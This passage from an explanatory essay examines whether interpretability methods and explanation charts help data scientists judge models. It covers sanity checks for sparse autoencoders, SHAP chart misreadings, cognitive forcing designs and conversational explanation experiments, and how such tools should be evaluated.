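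The illusion comes from looking only at the top of the list within a single dataset. Judging a census model from one local explanation is a similar mistake, but twenty sentences that agree seem more convincing than one explanation, even though they all come from the top of the same list.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

One reason for such mixed responses may be that a network represents more concepts than it has units, so that each unit takes part in several. Sparse autoencoders try to separate them. The network's activity at one word is a long list of numbers, $x$, and the autoencoder rebuilds it as

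$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is a fixed pattern of activity, which researchers call a feature, though it is unrelated to the columns of a dataset. The number $z_j$ is how strongly that feature is present at this word, and training pushes most of these numbers to zero. For Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, an autoencoder might rebuild 2,304 numbers using about 160 of its 73,728 features.

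Nobody can read 73,728 features by hand, so researchers give a language model the passages that activate a feature most and ask it to write a short label. They then test whether a language model can use the label to predict which other passages activate the feature. A high score on this test seems to show that the feature means something.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the random-weight check to this score in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models from the Pythia family, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. For comparison, they also fed a trained model random numbers in place of words, drawing new numbers each time a word appeared.

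In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped across the layers, while the scores for random inputs were near chance. The gap between trained and random weights was wider in the smaller models. This helps explain why Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that the score separated the two in a much smaller, one-layer network.

A random network can score well because it still responds consistently to its input. The same word produces similar activity each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active for that word and almost nothing else. Such a feature is easy to label, and the label is correct and predicts the feature's activity very well. But it would be a mistake to conclude that training created the feature or that the feature shows how the model reasons.

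Heap and colleagues measured how many different words activated each feature. In trained models, features responded to a wider range of words in later layers, as expected if they were becoming more abstract, while in random models they kept responding to only one or a few. So the autoencoders did find something different in the trained models, but the usual score didn't reflect this. Heap and colleagues say their result doesn't mean that sparse autoencoders fail to find what a model has learned.

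Other researchers seem to accept the result but dispute how much it matters. A contributor to *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion of the finding, summarises replies from Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others as saying that the results are valid but partly due to the procedure for writing and scoring labels. The summary is second-hand, but this explanation fits the finding about single words. If the procedure gives high scores to features that are easy to describe, random networks will score well because they have many such features.

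### Randomising the autoencoder instead

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder. In one version, the patterns $d_j$ were random and fixed. In another, the part that decides when each feature is active was random, apart from a threshold. In the third, the patterns started random and could move only a limited distance during training. If high scores prove that an autoencoder has found real features, these versions should score much worse than a normal one.

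| Test | Normal autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the original activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting activity from labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The results are close, but most of the closest matches came from the version whose patterns were not entirely random, because training could move them. Each pattern had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, so training could determine up to 36 per cent of the pattern's squared length. When the patterns stayed fixed, the score for rebuilding the activity fell to 0.58, and the score for changing facts was about 0.6. So some of the tests distinguish an autoencoder that learns its patterns from one that can't.

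The stronger evidence comes from artificial data, for which Korznikov and colleagues chose the features themselves and so knew the right answer. They made 3,200 features, mixed about 20 at a time into lists of 100 numbers, and trained four types of autoencoder to recover the features. When all the features were equally common, one popular type accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in the data but recovered only 3 features, while another type recovered nearly all of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real language, the best type recovered 43 per cent and the other three recovered between 7 and 9 per cent, mainly the most common ones.

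An autoencoder can therefore rebuild the data fairly well from the wrong parts, much as the formulas 2E and 5E − 3Y gave the same predictions. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a judgment of the method itself. Like Heap and colleagues, they relied mainly on language models to write and check the labels, so neither experiment shows how researchers react when they examine such features themselves.

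### Testing an explanation against a random network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to them. They had tested a very large number of spots without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual significance threshold, 1,000 tests on pure noise will produce about 50 false positives.

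The paper repeats the mistake on purpose with a version of BERT whose weights are random. It runs 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and finds internal measurements that correlate with whether a review is positive or negative. The standard correction for multiple tests would remove most or all of these correlations. But a small classifier trained on the same activity also tells positive reviews from negative ones better than chance, and the correction doesn't remove that result, because even a random network passes on some information about which words a review contains.

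The remedy is to compare each finding with results from networks with random weights. Suppose a classifier identifies positive reviews from the activity of a trained network with 82 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The researcher repeats the analysis on 99 copies of the network with random weights and gets 70 per cent on average and never more than 74. Since no random copy reaches 82, the finding passes the test with a p-value of 0.01, but training accounts for only about 12 of the 32 points above guessing. The paper reports that a formal test of this kind eliminated some false discoveries about such classifiers and greatly reduced many of the remaining effects.

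The paper calls this a low bar, because it can't help when several incompatible explanations fit a trained network equally well. Suppose a network contains two parts that can each recognise a negative review, and it answers "negative" if either of them does. One researcher switches off the first part, sees no change, and concludes that it is irrelevant. Another switches off only the second part, also sees no change, and concludes that the first part alone recognises negative reviews. Both conclusions would pass a comparison with random weights, because a random network couldn't do the task. The researchers would discover the problem only by switching off both parts at once.

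## Design changes and how well they work

Redesigning a chart might help data scientists notice and question faults that it already shows, but can't reveal faults that the underlying explanation leaves out. The spike at age 38 was visible on the screen, yet most of the technology company's participants missed it or accepted it. Researchers have proposed many design changes to prevent such mistakes, often at the end of papers that found the problem but did not test a solution.

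### Labels and scales

The simplest change is to state what the axis measures. About half of the practitioners in the scrambled-plot survey couldn't explain an axis labelled "Score" or "Shap value". In the observed sessions, a participant told Kaur and colleagues that the values were "just written on the plot with no context". A clearer label for the census model would be "change in the log-odds of earning over $50,000, compared with the model's average output". Few people know how much 1.4 on this scale matters, so the tool could add an example, such as that it would raise a probability of 25 per cent to 57 per cent.

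A better label should stop people from mistaking the score for the prediction or for a person's actual income. But it would not have helped the participant who read the spike correctly and decided it made sense. A better label could also make people overconfident, if Xuan and colleagues are right that people read too much into explanations they find easy to understand.

Using the same scale on every chart would let readers compare the sizes of contributions across charts. If one axis runs from −2 to 2 and another from −0.2 to 0.2, a contribution of 0.1 on the second looks as large as a contribution of 1.0 on the first. Participants who overlooked such differences misjudged how much each feature mattered. Even the participant who complained about the mismatched scales struggled to judge sizes on SHAP's force plot, which lays the contributions end to end along a line, and asked, "Am I supposed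 to have some sort of calipers?" However, a common scale would flatten small curves, so readers would need a way to enlarge them.

### Redrawing the age chart

To give readers a reason to doubt the data, a chart has to show something about the records behind the curve, which labels and scales don't do. The invented sample used earlier had 1,000 people, including 250 high earners, 25 of whom had their age wrongly changed to 38. The table shows what a redrawn chart could display around that age. To keep the arithmetic simple, the model uses only age and reproduces the rate of high earners at each age. Each age's contribution is the log-odds of being a high earner at that age minus the log-odds for the whole sample.

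| Age | Low earners | High earners | Contribution | 95% error bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 17 | 7 | +0.2 | −0.7 to 1.1 |
| 37 | 18 | 7 | +0.2 | −0.7 to 1.0 |
| 38 | 17 | 33 | +1.8 | 1.2 to 2.3 |
| 39 | 16 | 8 | +0.4 | −0.4 to 1.3 |
| 40 | 18 | 8 | +0.3 | −0.5 to 1.1 |

On the redrawn chart, the curve runs slightly above zero, jumps to 1.8 at age 38 and falls back. Each point has a vertical error bar, and two rows of columns beneath the curve show the number of low and high earners at each age. The low earners' columns stay almost level, but the high earners' column at 38 is more than four times as tall as those on either side.

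The error bars on their own would make the fault look more believable. With $h$ high earners and $l$ low earners, each bar extends in both directions by about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{h}+\frac{1}{l}}$$

Error bars get shorter as the number of people grows. The faulty script added 25 people at age 38, so that age has the shortest error bar of the five. A reader who has learned that short error bars indicate a reliable result would have more reason to accept the spike. The bars show only the uncertainty from having few records, and the calculation assumes every record is correct.

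The counts point to a mistake in the records. If 38-year-olds really were more likely to have high incomes, there would be fewer low earners among them. About 25 people of that age would include 16 or 17 high earners and 8 or 9 low earners. Instead, there are as many low earners as at the neighbouring ages, plus 25 extra high earners.

Some charting tools already draw a histogram under the curve, but wide columns can hide an error. If each column covered five years, the one for ages 36 to 40 would contain 149 people instead of 124, a difference that is easy to overlook. Counts would also do little to reveal the marital-status error described earlier, because "married" has no neighbouring values to compare it with.

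Kaur and colleagues (2024) mention displays of uncertainty as a promising direction but do not test them. Correll and colleagues leave the question of how disclosing uncertainty affects trust to future research, and they list it with attractive design as something that might make a display more persuasive. Error bars could become trust junk if they make a chart look rigorous without helping anyone judge the model.

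The tool could also show a chart from a model trained on shuffled labels. It would randomly reassign the incomes among the people in the data, retrain the model and redraw the chart. Any pattern in the new chart would be due to chance. Suppose the sample contained four people aged 79, three of them high earners. The original chart would have a tall spike at 79. But shuffling would give that age at least three high earners about one time in 20, so such a spike means little on a chart with dozens of ages.

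At 38, however, shuffled charts would almost never show a rate near 66 per cent. The comparison would correctly show that the spike is not due to chance, but a hurried reader might take this to mean that the model is sound. Shuffled labels can therefore help people recognise patterns that a model has learned from noise, but they can't show whether the records are correct.

### Making people stop and think

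One data scientist in Kaur and colleagues' study said the charts seemed designed for fast thinking, but "every detail about them requires that I think slow". The researchers concluded that tools should encourage deliberate reasoning. Medicine already uses cognitive forcing functions for this purpose, such as checklists or pauses that interrupt a quick judgement at the moment of decision.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether such devices make people rely less on bad advice from an AI. They analysed data from 199 people on Mechanical Turk, who looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Its mistakes were failures to recognise that ingredient in the photograph, so a careful person could catch them.

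Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, participants had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer first. The experiment also included a design without AI, and each participant tried two of the designs.

| | No AI | Explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to replace, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
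| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| "The system was complex" (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1–5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

People who used the forcing designs accepted wrong ingredients a quarter less often, but they still did much worse on those questions than people without an AI. They were also no more accurate overall than people who saw the explanation at once. Judging by the averages, they found the right ingredient slightly less often when the AI was right, about 67 per cent of the time instead of 72. Forcing is therefore most useful where accepting a wrong suggestion does more harm than rejecting a right one, as it often does when someone is deciding whether to deploy a model.

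The experiment also tested a version in which the AI displayed its confidence whenever it was unsure of its suggestion. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between this version and the one with an explanation alone.

Their abstract reports that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. In the direct comparison, though, the only significant difference was that people found the forcing designs more complex. Trust was 3.91 with an immediate explanation and 3.72 with forcing, a difference that could be due to chance. The wider claim relies on correlations showing that people who liked and trusted a system more did worse when its advice was wrong. The forcing designs do seem to reduce satisfaction, but only slightly.

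The benefits were also somewhat uneven. When the AI was wrong, few people chose both the right ingredient to replace and the best replacement. With cognitive forcing, that share rose from 2 to 11 per cent among people who enjoy effortful thinking and from 3 to 6 per cent among the others, though the second increase was not statistically significant. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient to replace.

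### Writing down a hypothesis first

A tool could force data scientists to think about a chart by hiding it until they have sketched or described what they expect. Someone who had written "income rises steadily until about 50" would then have to explain the spike. One participant in the 2020 sessions told Kaur and colleagues that without a hypothesis it was "hard to evaluate what the tool tells me".

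Committing to an answer first doesn't guarantee that people will resist wrong advice from an AI. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), each participant judged ten loan applicants alone and named the three features that mattered most to their decision. They then saw an AI's advice and could change their answer. One version of the explanation tool compared those three features with what the model used. People with this version were no better at resisting wrong advice than people with an ordinary dashboard.

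Hypotheses can also make people inflexible. In the Titanic study by Naqvi and colleagues, many experts stopped consulting some of the charts once they felt they understood enough. A form with a field for a hypothesis would probably work better if users also had to state what pattern would prove the hypothesis wrong, but an experiment would need to test this.

### Building in some work

In the 2024 trial by Kaur and colleagues, people without ready-made charts did better, so the researchers proposed "optimally effortful" designs. These would require enough work to keep people engaged without exhausting them. But the trial could not separate the effect of the extra work from the effect of the charts, so the proposal is still a hypothesis.

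A tool could start by requiring users to open the records behind the largest spike, or run a supplied line of code that counts people by age and income, before they record a deployment decision. This would make the most useful check faster, whereas a compulsory 30-second wait only delays a quick answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people check when the benefit exceeds the effort, so making the check easier should help even if the tool doesn't require it.

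### Showing disagreements and limits

Naqvi and colleagues suggest showing experts where explanation methods disagree, by letting them compare methods side by side and see how SHAP values change with different settings. The aim is to counter the belief that a single chart is the definitive account of a model. They did not test this, and participants in Krishna and colleagues' study often settled disagreements by picking a familiar method. A useful display would therefore need labels showing what each method compares. For the lending model described earlier, the labels could show that one bar compares the applicant with somebody new to their job and the other with the average applicant.

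*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which people accepted fewer wrong answers from language models when the explanation contained inconsistencies. This gives some indirect support for showing contradictions. But while an inconsistency within an answer suggests an error, two charts can differ and both be correct because they measure different things. Someone who treats every difference as an error might discard a sound explanation.

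Kaur and colleagues also suggest seamful design, an idea from research on computers built into everyday surroundings. A seamful design leaves visible some of the imperfections that designers usually try to hide, so that people can take them into account. For example, a chart of the census model could include a note saying that "Education" and "EducationNum" contain the same information, so neither bar shows how important education is.

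Earlier experiments imply that such notes should be specific. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' warning about an odd combination of rooms closed the gap between people who saw the apartment model's workings and people who didn't. When people saw only a model's predictions, Adebayo and colleagues' general warning about spurious signals did not help them tell sound models from faulty ones. But a tool can warn about a specific problem only if its designers thought to test for it.

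### Why the tutorials did not suffice

Giving data scientists a tutorial may not be enough to make them understand the charts. Kaur and colleagues wrote tutorials for the practitioners in the 2020 studies, using the tools' own documentation and including a light overview of the mathematics and a guide to the charts. Even so, very few people in the survey could describe the score axis accurately. They may not have read the tutorial, or may not have been able to apply it half an hour later.

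Naqvi and colleagues report that novices in the Titanic study spent an average of about eight minutes on theirs, and experts about six. Several experts still could not work out how SHAP calculated its values. Practice may have helped more. Novices who at first found the dependence plots cluttered read them more accurately by the end, which the researchers attribute partly to having to think aloud. The study had no comparison group for this improvement, so it cannot establish the cause.

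The content of the training matters too. A tutorial that explains log-odds can prevent a misreading, but it doesn't teach anyone to question a spike. He and colleagues cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a tutorial that revealed an AI system's limitations reduced overreliance. An equivalent tutorial for data scientists would have them practise on corrupted data and then show them which faults they had missed. The maze experiment gave its participants similar feedback on their mistakes.

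People also have to apply their training when they make a decision. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies of doctors in which forcing functions improved diagnosis more than educational strategies did. This is a reason to build a short check into the tool even when everyone has been trained.

### Pairing novices with experts

Naqvi and colleagues propose using the differences between novices and experts instead of trying to remove them through training. A mixed team might combine the novices' thoroughness with the experts' scepticism.

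The researchers suggest that team members record their interpretations separately before discussing them, and that the tool keep a log of disagreements. For audits, the tool could show the same explanation at different levels of detail to people in different roles. The researchers studied participants individually, so they did not observe any of this in practice.

Having two people read the plots separately could help catch more faults. Four of the 11 people at the technology company noticed the badly filled ages. If two such people worked separately and their oversights were unrelated, at least one would notice the fault about 60 per cent of the time. For the duplicate job categories, which only one of the 11 noticed, the figure would be 17 per cent. The improvement would be smaller if people miss faults for the same reasons.

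Noticing a fault helps only if it changes the team's decision. If a novice pointed out the spike at 38, an expert might confidently explain it away by blaming SHAP, as several experts in the Titanic study did with strange patterns. Recording the novice's observation before the expert responds would at least let someone else check it.

### Explaining charts in conversation

Data scientists can also ask a language model to explain a chart's axis or summarize the chart in plain language, and the answer may prevent a misreading. But a fluent answer can make a weak explanation more convincing.

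He and colleagues tested both possibilities in their loan experiment with 306 people, over three-quarters of whom had no background in machine learning. The AI's advice was right for 70 per cent of the applicants. One group saw only the advice, while another also had a dashboard with SHAP charts, dependence plots and other explanations. Two groups got the same explanations through a scripted conversation, and one of these also got the reminders about their chosen features. A fifth group could type questions to a system built on GPT-4, which is now an old language model. The table leaves out the group with reminders, whose results were similar to the dashboard group's.

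| | Advice only | Dashboard | Scripted conversation | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer | 35% | 50% | 60% | 48% |
| Kept a right first answer when the advice was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |
| Average time (minutes) | 22 | 34 | 52 | 62 |

All the explanation tools made people more likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one. People with the language model did this most often, and significantly more often than people with the dashboard. Each person's score on this measure is rough, because the AI was wrong about only three of the ten applicants. The groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly.

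People with the language model spent almost three times as long as people who saw only the advice, but were much worse at resisting wrong advice. These results imply that whether extra time improves judgement depends on how people use it, although the success of the no-tool group in the 2024 trial might suggest that more time leads to better judgement.

According to the abstract, the conversational interface improved understanding, but people's ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between it and the dashboard. The language-model group did significantly worse than the other groups given explanations on the objective measure, which compared the features people named as important to their own decision with SHAP's ranking. This measure partly captures agreement with the model, because a person could understand what the model relied on and still base their own decision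 on other features.

The researchers think the explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth, and that the language model strengthened it by sounding plausible. The results fit that interpretation, although the language-model group was a follow-up that was not in the preregistered plan.

Other experiments help separate the effect of an explanation from that of conversation. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* reports that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether correct or incorrect. Sources increased reliance on correct answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on incorrect ones. The study used factual questions, and its explanations argued for an answer without describing how the model had reached it. For a chart, the equivalent of a source would be a link from each statement to the relevant records. For example,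 a summary saying that "being 38 strongly increases predicted income" would link to the records of the 50 people it is based on.

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, adding a written narrative to the same data did not significantly change people's confidence, so text does not always persuade. The danger may be greater when people can ask follow-up questions. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) studied 77 people who completed three tasks with a language model whose responses contained planted misinformation. Participants who relied most on the model often went back to its responses. Some hesitated and questioned it further, but eventually accepted its answers.

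None of these experiments measured data scientists using a language model to decide whether to deploy a model. Asking the language model to write a test of the data would be much more useful than asking it to describe the chart again, and a practitioner could do that. But the results give no reason to expect that adding a chat interface will reduce unwarranted confidence by itself.

### Would people stop using the tools?

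The main objection to most of these changes is that busy data scientists may abandon a tool that makes them wait, write hypotheses and open records, and then lose whatever benefit it had. Some people in the 2020 sessions and the Titanic study gave up on the charts, and the 2024 dashboards tired people without making them think harder.

But those people were mostly reacting to confusing explanations or awkward controls, and a deliberate check can avoid both. In the meal experiment, people liked the forcing designs significantly more than working without an AI. The experts Naqvi and colleagues observed preferred the denser charts because they could compare cases and draw their own conclusions. They called the simple bar charts "too simplistic". Novices preferred the bar charts, so a design that demands more attention could satisfy experts but put novices off.

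Losing some users might also be acceptable. Suppose that 36 of 100 data scientists find a fault with the current tool, 60 would find it with a more demanding one, and only 10 would find it with no tool. Switching to the demanding tool would increase the number who find the fault as long as more than 52 of the 100 kept using it. These numbers are invented, and the 10 could be too low. People who abandon a tool may do better than before if they investigate the data directly, as the no-tool group's results suggest, but probably not if they look only at test accuracy.

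The experiments can't settle the objection because they paid people to finish a short task. Asking people how much they would like to use a system is a poor substitute for observing whether they still use it a month later. Until someone runs that study, it makes sense to reserve the most demanding checks for important decisions, such as deployment, and keep everyday exploration quick.

### What an evaluation should measure

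Tool developers often ask users how satisfied they are and how easy the tool is to use. These ratings can improve while users' judgement gets worse. In the trust-junk experiment by Correll and colleagues, people who saw every irrelevant chart rated their satisfaction with the explanation at 34.2, compared with 26.4 in the other groups. They also followed the discriminatory model more often when doing so was a mistake. In the loan experiment, people's ratings of the explanations' clarity, completeness and usefulness did not differ significantly between the tools, although the language-model group did worst on the objective measure of understanding.

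An evaluation should compare the decisions data scientists make about sound and faulty models, with and without the tool. Users can be satisfied with a tool that doesn't improve these decisions.

| | No tool | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean satisfaction (1–7) | n/a | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Would deploy the sound model | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Would deploy the faulty model | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Tool A is more popular, but it makes people more willing to deploy both models, especially the faulty one. Tool B makes them much less willing to deploy the faulty model without making them reject the sound one. Evaluators who measured only satisfaction would recommend Tool A.

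Researchers should report which kinds of fault people found, because an average can hide that a tool works for spikes but fails for duplicate categories. They should also count false alarms on the sound model. To test whether people can read the charts, researchers should include questions that people cannot answer from the chart, with "can't tell" as the right response. People should rate their confidence after each question, so that researchers can report average confidence separately for right and wrong answers.

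It would also help to record what people do after they notice something odd. One ING participant questioned a spike but did not pursue it. A log of which records people opened and which tests they ran would show whether they investigated. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* links mouse and keyboard activity to overreliance on chatbots, and similar data might reveal when someone is accepting a chart without checking it. Researchers would first have to confirm that the signals work for charts, since a long pause could mean either careful thought or a break from the task.
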